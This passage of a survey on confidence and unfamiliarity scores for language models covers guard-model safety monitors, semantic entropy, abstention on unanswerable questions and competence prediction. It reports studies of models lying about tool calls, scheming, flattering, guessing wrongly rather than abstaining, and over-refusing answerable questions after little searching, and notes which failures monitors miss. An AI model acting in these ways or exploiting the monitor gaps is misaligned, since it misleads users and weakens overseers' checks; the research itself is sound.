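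This is consistent with the results on recall. A model is more likely to know a popular fact before an update, but the update may also be more likely to damage that knowledge. A score based on page views or pretraining frequency would be the same before and after the update, so it couldn't reflect the change. The experiment used falsehoods as updates to keep the comparison controlled, and genuine corrections may do less harm.

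### New answers to familiar questions

In 2026, AI models solved open problems in mathematics, for which no training data contained a correct answer. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is a non-zero constant. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

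Mathematicians had written about the conjecture for decades, so a prompt that states it would probably look familiar by any of the usual measures. The result is therefore poor evidence that models can handle unfamiliar prompts. But the answer was new, so the result does show that a correct answer can lie outside the training data.

A score that depends only on the prompt would also be the same for this success and every failed attempt at the same problem. A monitor could score the answer instead, and the cipher results suggest that improbable answers are more often wrong. But a monitor that withheld improbable answers might well have withheld the counterexample. Anyone can check the counterexample directly, which gives much better evidence of whether it is correct than how familiar it looks.

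### Unfamiliarity scores in safety monitors

Unfamiliarity may be more useful for catching kinds of harmful behaviour that developers didn't foresee. Many developers use a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is unsafe. These models are trained on known kinds of harm. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an unfamiliarity score can help them detect new ones.

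Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution, shares the abbreviation MOOD with the materials benchmark mentioned earlier but is unrelated to it. Commercial guard models have already seen so many kinds of harm that finding new ones is difficult. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations and left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), extreme flattery, scheming and lying about failed tool calls. They combined the two scores as

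S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD,

and chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the detection of familiar harms. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1 per cent of familiar, safe conversations. To test for false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless input, they translated safe conversations into Swahili. The table gives the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, in percentages.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar harms caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
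|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| With perplexity | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| With both | 45.7 | 97.8 |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8 | 7.6 |

The gain averaged seven points but varied widely by type of misbehaviour. Using both scores raised detection of jailbreaks from 46.3 to 70.0 per cent and detection of scheming from 37.1 to 51.4 per cent. But the combined monitor caught less than 3 per cent of the insecure code and of the two kinds of deception about tools, about the same as the guard model alone. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity worked well when many words in a response were unusual, as in extreme flattery. A lie about a tool call may involve only a few unusual words, and averaging over the conversation hides them.

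Adding an unfamiliarity score also worked better than using a much larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times its size.

Unfamiliarity helps here for much the same reason it helps with new classes. The guard model was not trained on the new kind of harm and misses most cases of it, so even a crude warning adds information. The Swahili conversations are closer to covariate shift. The guard model correctly passed every one of them, but the distance score flagged nearly all.

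The extra detections also come with more false alarms than the comparison suggests, because the 1 per cent limit on false alarms applies only to familiar conversations. If a tenth of harmless traffic resembled the Swahili test, the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance would flag 10.7 per cent of all harmless conversations, against 0.9 per cent for the guard model alone. The guard model would also catch more harm if it were allowed as many false alarms.

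Adding 20 Swahili examples would reduce the figure from 10.7 to about 1.7 per cent. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that developers review false alarms and add the harmless ones to the reference data. This works for kinds of input that have already turned up, and someone has to review each new kind. A possible drawback, which they didn't measure, is that once Swahili is familiar, the language no longer makes a harmful conversation stand out, so the guard model has to detect the harm itself.

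## Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A monitor can also measure how uncertain a language model is about its own answer. Low confidence suggests that the answer may be wrong. But some questions have no right answer, because they rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary fact or ask about something nobody knows. Any direct answer to them is wrong, just as any label an image classifier gives an input from a new class is wrong, but a language model can point out the problem or decline to answer.

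### Confidence scores from the output

The score that takes the least compute is sequence probability, which is the answer's log-perplexity with the sign reversed. But it depends on how the answer is worded. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that say a bridge opened in 1932, yet divide that probability among "1932", "In 1932" and "It opened in 1932".

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the meaning instead, in three steps:

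1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. A second model decides this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose six of ten sampled answers give 1932 in various wordings, three give 1933 and one gives 1930. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.30 bits. If all ten gave 1932, the entropy would be zero however much the wording varied, even if the bridge opened in 1931.

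Two other scores come from questions put to the model about its own answers. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its proposed answer being true when that answer is included in the prompt. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it assigns, before answering, to being able to answer correctly. Both scores use the model's probabilities rather than its written reply. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1, P(IK) is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

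### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested some of these scores on four small models with three to eight billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams). They also trained a correctness probe, which reads the model's activations before it starts to answer, and combined it with the other scores. The table gives the AUROC for errors, averaged over the four models.

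| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Correctness probe | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Sequence probability and probe | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy and probe | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The probe adds a lot to sequence probability but little to semantic entropy. It raised semantic entropy's AUROC in only five of the twelve combinations of model and question set, all with Qwen or Gemma models. Each test used about 150 questions, so small differences may be noise. However, the probe needs no extra samples, while semantic entropy here needed ten per question.

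The probe helped most where semantic entropy did not separate wrong answers from right ones. On TriviaQA, many of the Qwen model's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Combining the probe with semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91.

Such a cluster can make a low error rate impossible even when the AUROC is good. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Of the 1,000 answers, 600 have zero entropy, and 60 of those are wrong. Suppose also that semantic entropy ranks the other 400 answers perfectly, with all 160 right ones ahead of the 240 wrong ones. The AUROC is then 0.88. With a target error rate of 10 per cent, the system can answer 777 questions. With a target of 5 per cent, it can't answer any. A threshold has to accept or reject the whole cluster,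 so the lowest error rate the system can reach is 60 wrong answers out of 760, or 7.9 per cent.

Phillips and colleagues saw a floor of this kind with Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions. Semantic entropy had the best AUROC of any score there, 0.81, but neither it nor the other entropy-based scores could bring the error rate below 15 per cent without refusing nearly every question. Adding the probe lowered the AUROC to 0.79 but improved the excess AURC from 0.132 to 0.114 and brought error rates closer to strict targets. An operator who chose by AUROC would have picked the score that was worse at meeting those targets.

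### Questions that have no answer

All the questions in those tests had correct answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) also included unanswerable questions. The study tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on samples from a question set called SelfAware. Half the questions in each sample were unanswerable. Each question fell into one of three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable but answered wrongly, or unanswerable.

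For a fair comparison, Wagner trained one simple classifier on the model's output confidence (its average token log-probability and its uncertainty about the first token) and another of the same kind on its hidden states (the internal activations at the end of the question). The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Source | Right against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable questions |
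|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden states | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, show why one score can't detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The scores are standardised, so only the differences between them matter.

| Score | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
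| Answerability, from hidden states | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Output confidence is about the same for wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The answerability score clearly separates unanswerable questions but barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of training, the score still placed them with the correctly answered ones. This suggests that the overlap isn't just due to the training labels, which put both kinds of answerable question in one class.

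The near-perfect 0.97–0.99 is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical and its answerable ones are mostly factual, so the two kinds use different words. A classifier that only counted the words in each question, without using a language model, reached 0.87. Asking the models directly, as P(IK) does, also worked in some cases. It reached 0.88 with Gemma and 0.81 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 with the three Qwen models.

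Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", some of which rest on a false premise. The questions with and without false premises come from the same forum and period, so their wording differs much less.

| Signal for a false premise | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
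| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |

The hidden states still give the best signal, but it is much weaker. A simpler probe that compares the two groups' average activations did slightly better, at 0.74 to 0.78. Classifiers trained on SelfAware reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without retraining, so at least part of what they learned was not specific to SelfAware's wording.

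Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy, which Wagner did not, in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. On three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, semantic entropy's average AUROC for spotting the unanswerable ones was between 0.42 and 0.60, depending on the model. A model can give the same answer ten times to a question with a false premise, and it can give ten different answers to a hard but answerable question.

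Poor detection also limits how much prompting can help. Llama 3.1 8B normally answered questions with false premises without objecting. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption, it objected to 74 per cent of the false premises but also to 57 per cent of the sound ones. When Wagner used the hidden-state probe to choose which questions got the instruction, the model objected to 42 per cent of false premises and 14 per cent of sound ones. With equal numbers of each, the share of objections aimed at a false premise would rise from 56 to 75 per cent. Even when the model objected to a false premise, its correction was sometimes false too.

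### Two thresholds and two error budgets

If wrong answers and unanswerable questions need different signals, a system can give each its own threshold. Wagner's policy answers only when

answerability ≥ τ_A and answer confidence ≥ τ_C.

Each kind of failure also has its own budget. The system may answer at most 15 per cent of unanswerable questions and let through at most 50 per cent of the wrong answers the model would give to answerable ones. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions and checked the budgets on another, using binomial bounds like those used to certify an error rate. The next table gives coverage, which here means the share of the model's right answers that the system kept. A dash means that the policy failed the check on at least one budget.

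| Policy | Gemma 2B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.31 | – |
| Answerability only | – | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Two thresholds | – | – | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Learned combination of both signals | 0.88 | – | 0.81 | – |

With Llama, the two-threshold policy kept 75% of the right answers, compared with 31% for answer confidence alone. Confidence does badly because unanswerable questions look like ordinary wrong answers, so excluding them requires a strict threshold that also removes many right answers. A classifier that merged the two signals into one score kept slightly more (81%), but it has a single threshold, so an operator can't adjust for the two kinds of failure separately.

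These results come from very few questions. Llama's test set contained 16 right answers, so the comparison is between twelve and five of them. Over 100 random splits of the data, the policy was certified 68 times with Llama, and its average coverage was 0.59. With a third Qwen model of three billion parameters, no policy met both budgets.

The budgets also allow many errors. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the model gets 210 of the others right and 290 wrong, matching Llama's 42 per cent accuracy. A policy that used up both budgets would answer 75 unanswerable questions and give 145 wrong answers, but at a coverage of 0.75 it would give only about 158 right ones. Llama did much better on the questions used for certification, where the policy answered none of 41 unanswerable questions and let through 3 of 18 wrong answers. But the guarantee is only that errors stay within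 the budgets, and there was too little data to certify tighter limits on wrong answers.

Because the signal is weaker for false premises, a system had to refuse at least three-quarters of the sound CREPE questions to answer no more than 15 per cent of those with false premises.

### Why models answer when they shouldn't

A model may answer a question even when its activations contain evidence that the question is unanswerable. Nguyen and colleagues compared the score of the top token that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", with the score of the top token that would begin anything else. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81 across ten models and three question sets. The gap does far better than semantic entropy because it measures the model's tendency to decline, not its certainty about an answer. Even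 so, answering scored higher than abstaining on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

They then looked for the parts of each network that drive this choice. Those that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier that used these parts directly was correct 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the gap itself. It also reduced abstentions on answerable questions from 32 to 13 per cent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in reasoning models. Their internal states distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their responses often failed to identify the unsolvable ones.

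Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one might give partial credit. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

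They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with c = 1 − t, so a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, and the other guesses and gets 4 of the 40 right. The guesser has the higher accuracy, 64% to 60%. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the guesser scores 64 − 108 = −44 and the other model scores 60.

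This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from tests of 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the model has to give the dose without being told the dog's weight. The researchers also made questions unanswerable by deleting the background information from maths and science problems.

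Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained correctly 24 per cent less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing information. In some cases there was doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. Letting the models reason at greater length raised accuracy on answerable questions, while abstention stayed the same or got worse. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

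Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model after each stage of post-training. The early stages mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made it worse. This fits the argument about incentives, because that reward favoured definite answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the automatic judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels only 88 per cent of the time.

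### Does training a model to abstain help?

Developers can also train the model to abstain instead of adding an external threshold. TruthRL, one such method, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which is the scoring rule above with t = 0.5. It is hard to compare with a threshold because the two systems may answer different numbers of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions.

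TruthRL made fewer errors because its training had also made the model more accurate, not because it was better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84 per cent of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, almost the same share as for a semantic-entropy threshold on the original model. The share for sequence probability was 59 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and then added a correctness probe with a threshold. When this approach answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, its average error rate was 26.0 per cent, compared with 26.9 for TruthRL and 31.5 for the same kind of probe without the accuracy training. The improvement over TruthRL is small, but this approach also lets an operator adjust the threshold later. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence scores less informative, but refitting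 the probe largely avoided this.

The experiment also suggests that changing the score may not be enough to change behaviour. When TruthRL's reward for abstaining is raised from −0.5 to 0.5, the confidence an ideal model needs to answer should rise from 0.25 to 0.75. But coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

### When some errors cost more than others

A confidence target treats all errors alike, but a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer to a practice problem. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave each of 15,000 questions its own error cost L. Half the questions are answerable, and the other half come from AbstentionBench and call for a refusal. Right answers and proper refusals earn 1 point, an error loses L points and a needless refusal loses C points. For an answerable question with probability p of a right answer, answering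 is at least as good as refusing when

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C, or p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

With C = 2, the value the study mainly used, the required confidence is 0 when L is 2, 0.5 when L is 5 and 0.86 when L is 20. If needless refusals are not penalized (C = 0), the rule becomes p ≥ L/(1 + L), which is the confidence target of Kalai and colleagues for a wrong-answer penalty of L.

To set the penalties for errors, language models compared questions four at a time and picked the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm. Their ranking of 1,500 questions correlated at 0.71 with a ranking from 25 people. UtilityAUC, the study's summary score, averages the points a system earns as it keeps more and more of its responses and replaces the rest with refusals. It runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

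| Model | Answerable questions right (%) | Proper refusals (%) | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0 | 62.4 | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0 | 81.9 | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7 | 91.9 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3 | 78.5 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high thinking | 76.6 | 62.5 | 0.732 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 0.748 |
| MiMo V2.5, thinking | 73.7 | 57.6 | 0.691 |

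GPT-5.6 Sol answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5 but refused fewer of those it should have refused, and its overall score was slightly lower. Lei and colleagues tested four models with and without thinking, and in all four, thinking also increased correct answers and reduced correct refusals. The pattern from AbstentionBench therefore persists in 2026 models. The gain outweighed the loss in some of the four models but not in others.

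The ranking also depends on the benchmark's mix of questions. Half require a refusal, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use, which favours cautious models. The ranking changed little for C between 0.5 and 4, but substantially from 16 upwards, where needless refusals are penalised heavily. Models' stated confidence ordered their responses better than their choice to answer or refuse. Asking them to consider the risk of each question before answering had inconsistent effects.

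### Cautious models and selective models

Some of the newest models abstain often, but that doesn't show that they abstain on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question had an option to abstain and appeared in two versions, one with the right answer and one with another wrong answer in its place.

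GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra almost never abstained when the right answer was available. Three Claude models abstained on 36 to 49 per cent of those questions, and the model listed as ChatGPT Astra on 63 per cent. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was largest, at about 11 points, for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the only two models with a statistically clear increase. Astra still had the best overall accuracy when correct abstentions counted as right.

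Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is available. But the questions are specialised, and a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain. The test therefore doesn't distinguish needless caution from an accurate judgement that the model's answer would probably have been wrong.

Two tests of agents, which use tools to gather evidence before answering, come closer to making this distinction. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answered questions about changes in land from satellite images, and some questions could not be answered from the available evidence. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 attempts at those questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35. But Astra also abstained in 39 per cent of attempts at answerable questions that involved recognising something, compared with 4 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 5 per cent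 for Sol. When Astra abstained on these answerable questions, it had usually stopped after about two tool calls, and in 95 per cent of cases it had not looked at an image. Many of its abstentions therefore resulted more from searching too little than from missing evidence.

*Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) asked models to investigate crimes in a simulated city. The GPT-6 models abstained on the shooting cases, where every model that gave an answer lost points. Astra and GPT-6 Sol also abstained when asked to identify someone's home, a task most models solved. Each model attempted each kind of task only once, so the results can't show how reliably any of them tells the two situations apart.

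## Predicting success before the attempt

Semantic entropy and similar scores require the model to answer first, often several times. An operator may want to know beforehand whether an attempt is worthwhile, for instance to pass a hard question to a stronger model or a person. Estimating this from the question alone is a form of competence estimation. To do this, engineers can read the model's activations, train the model to judge its own ability, or compare the abilities the question requires with those the model has shown on earlier tasks.

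### Reading the activations

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested one of the simplest kinds of correctness probe. They gave each model a set of trivia questions, saved the activations h of one layer at the last token of each question, and then let the model answer. If μ_true is the average activation for questions the model got right and μ_false the average for those it got wrong, the direction from wrong to right is

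w = μ_true − μ_false.

The score of a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀw / ‖w‖.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. If μ_true is (4, 5) and μ_false is (1, 1), then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A question with activations (5, 2) scores (2.5 × 3 − 1 × 4)/5 = 0.7, which puts it slightly on the side of right answers.

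They trained this probe on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Then they applied it, unchanged, to questions about birth years, the countries of cities and Olympic gold medals, to simple sums such as 5 plus 2, and to GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. For comparison, they trained a text-based predictor for each model on the same trivia, using only an embedding of the question, a list of 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model that represents the question's meaning. The table gives the AUROC for predicting right answers, with the probe first and the text-based predictor second.

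| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Simple sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
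| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

On trivia, the text-based predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. A more flexible version built from decision trees beat the probe for all six, but did worse than the simpler version on every other factual set. Both versions had probably learned which trivia topics are hard for a model, which helps little with birth years or cities. The probe beat the text-based predictor on all the new factual sets, except for Qwen on medals. The models' stated confidence usually predicted success poorly, although Llama 3.3 70B's reached 0.91 on simple sums, higher than the probe.

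On GSM8K, the probe performed close to chance, and even picking the best layer in hindsight raised the AUROC to at most 0.68. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual correctness and correctness in mathematical reasoning differently. But the same probe worked well on simple sums, so the difficulty may come from the number of steps rather than the arithmetic. The models got only 11 to 44 per cent of the GSM8K problems right, far below what such models usually manage when they write out their working. The result may therefore not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

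It is also unclear how much of the signal is specific to the answer. With Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and "I don't know" replies scored very low. One high-scoring error put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. The probe may partly measure how well the model recognises a name, like the "known entity" directions that Ferrando and colleagues found. If so, it would tend to miss errors about famous people. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, another sign that a probe can pick up cues that work only on its own training data.

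### Training a model to assess itself

A model can also learn to judge for itself whether it will succeed. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Prompting alone didn't work well, as every model they prompted, including models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to attempt more maths problems than it could solve.

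To get training labels, the researchers let each model attempt every question five times. They counted a maths problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right. For science questions, they required at least three right answers, because the questions were multiple-choice and lucky guesses were more likely. A question that a model has a 20 per cent chance of getting right on each attempt would count as solvable 67 per cent of the time under the maths rule, but only 6 per cent of the time under the science rule. A model's first answer to a "solvable" maths problem may therefore well be wrong.

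The most direct approach is to fine-tune the model to output the label. After this training, six models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families kept on average 33.7 per cent of their original accuracy in maths and 19.9 per cent in science. The loss in maths varied greatly, with Qwen3-8B keeping 89 per cent of its accuracy and OLMo2-7B keeping 2 per cent. The training adjusted all of a model's weights to produce a one-word decision and did not reward working out a solution.

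The labels also became outdated when a model lost ability during training. As Qwen3-4B trained on science questions, its decisions increasingly matched the original labels but became less accurate about what it could still solve. Yang and colleagues therefore retested every model after training and judged its decisions against the new results.

Labels don't have to cause this damage. When the model also learned to write a reason before its decision, it kept 83 to 91 per cent of its accuracy on average. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, preserved nearly all of that accuracy but led to less accurate decisions than reinforcement learning did.

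In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes a short analysis and a decision, and receives +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm compares 16 responses to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. If all 16 reach the same decision, they all earn the same reward and none is better, so training began with questions on which the decisions differed. Without this warm-up, Qwen3-8B chose to solve 484 of the 490 maths test problems. Reinforcement learning after the warm-up produced better decisions and kept accuracy at about 101 per cent of its original level in maths and 102 per cent in science.

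The next table compares the result with methods that need no training. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate" decisions. Internal confidence is similar to P(IK) but also uses the model's inner layers. Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, maths / science | OLMo2-7B, maths / science |
|---|---|---|
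| Trained self-assessment | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| Internal confidence | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.63 |
| Perplexity of the question | 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.42 |
| Sequence probability of one answer | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.59 |
| Self-consistency of five answers | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Random decisions | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.49 |

For Qwen3-4B on maths, the best untrained method that used only the question scored 0.57. Trained self-assessment did much better than that, and slightly better than self-consistency. On science, self-consistency was clearly ahead for both models. But it requires five full solutions, while Qwen3-4B's maths self-assessment took about 151 tokens.

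The perplexity of the question is an unfamiliarity score, and on maths it did worse than random decisions. Problems that scored as more familiar were solvable less often than the others. One possible reason is that the hardest problems came from a well-known competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and have appeared in many places online.

In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues tested a probe that leaves the model unchanged. On maths, the probe scored 0.70 with Qwen3-1.7B and 0.71 with Qwen3-4B, while reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. On science, the probe scored 0.55 and 0.56, while reinforcement learning scored 0.66 and 0.67. An engineer who can't risk changing the main model could still use a probe, but its predictions would be less accurate.

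Much of the success on maths may come from recognising a problem's source. The test mixed easy GSM8K problems with AIME problems and a third set of intermediate difficulty. When the researchers shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source, macro-F1 fell by only 3.4 to 9.6 points. Qwen3-4B's score was 33 points above random, so most of its lead came from telling the sources apart. That ability is still useful to an operator whose questions vary that much in difficulty, but less useful if the questions are all of one kind.

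A test on 722 coding problems gives better evidence that the models learned something about their own abilities. The researchers compared two Qwen models' decisions about which problems to delegate with a rule that delegated the same number, choosing those that were hardest for another model, OLMoE. The Qwen models' decisions had a macro-F1 about 0.05 to 0.06 higher, even though the rule used 32 tested OLMoE solutions per problem.

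The decisions were also useful in practice. Qwen3-4B alone got 69 per cent of the maths problems right, and a much larger Qwen model got 86 per cent. When Qwen3-4B's decisions determined which 73 of the 490 problems went to the larger model, accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when the same number were sent at random.

### Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities

The text-based predictor that competed with the probe is an assessor, a separate model that predicts another model's success. An assessor needs only the questions and a record of past results, so it also works for models whose weights are private. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the embedding with ratings of what each question demands.

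They wrote 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere. For example, a well-known puzzle about a girl who is wrong about where her marble is might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A 19th measure is how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of these questions, and GPT-4o's ratings on that sample had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with their consensus.

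A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate ability in logical reasoning, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand exceeds the logical one, plot the success rate at each level, and fit a curve. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. Adding more level-5 questions to the test would lower the model's average accuracy but would not change its ability score.

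In the paper's example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's ability exceeds the demand on every scale except the second, where it falls two levels short, so the predicted result is failure. If the second scale were logical reasoning, a developer would also know why the model was likely to fail. A new version with a logical reasoning ability of 4 would have about an even chance of answering correctly.

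Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 language models to predict the model's probability of success from the 19 numbers. They compared these forests with a random forest that used averaged word embeddings and with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate of the 15 models. For the last two columns, the training data excluded whole tasks or whole benchmarks.

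| Input to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures, but they held up better on new benchmarks. Their predicted probabilities of success were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates was about 4 percentage points for demand ratings and 12 for the fine-tuned model.

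The demand-based assessor predicted reasoning models' results less well than its averages suggest. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.70 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Today's strongest models would presumably answer even more of these questions correctly, so the battery would need harder ones to predict their failures.

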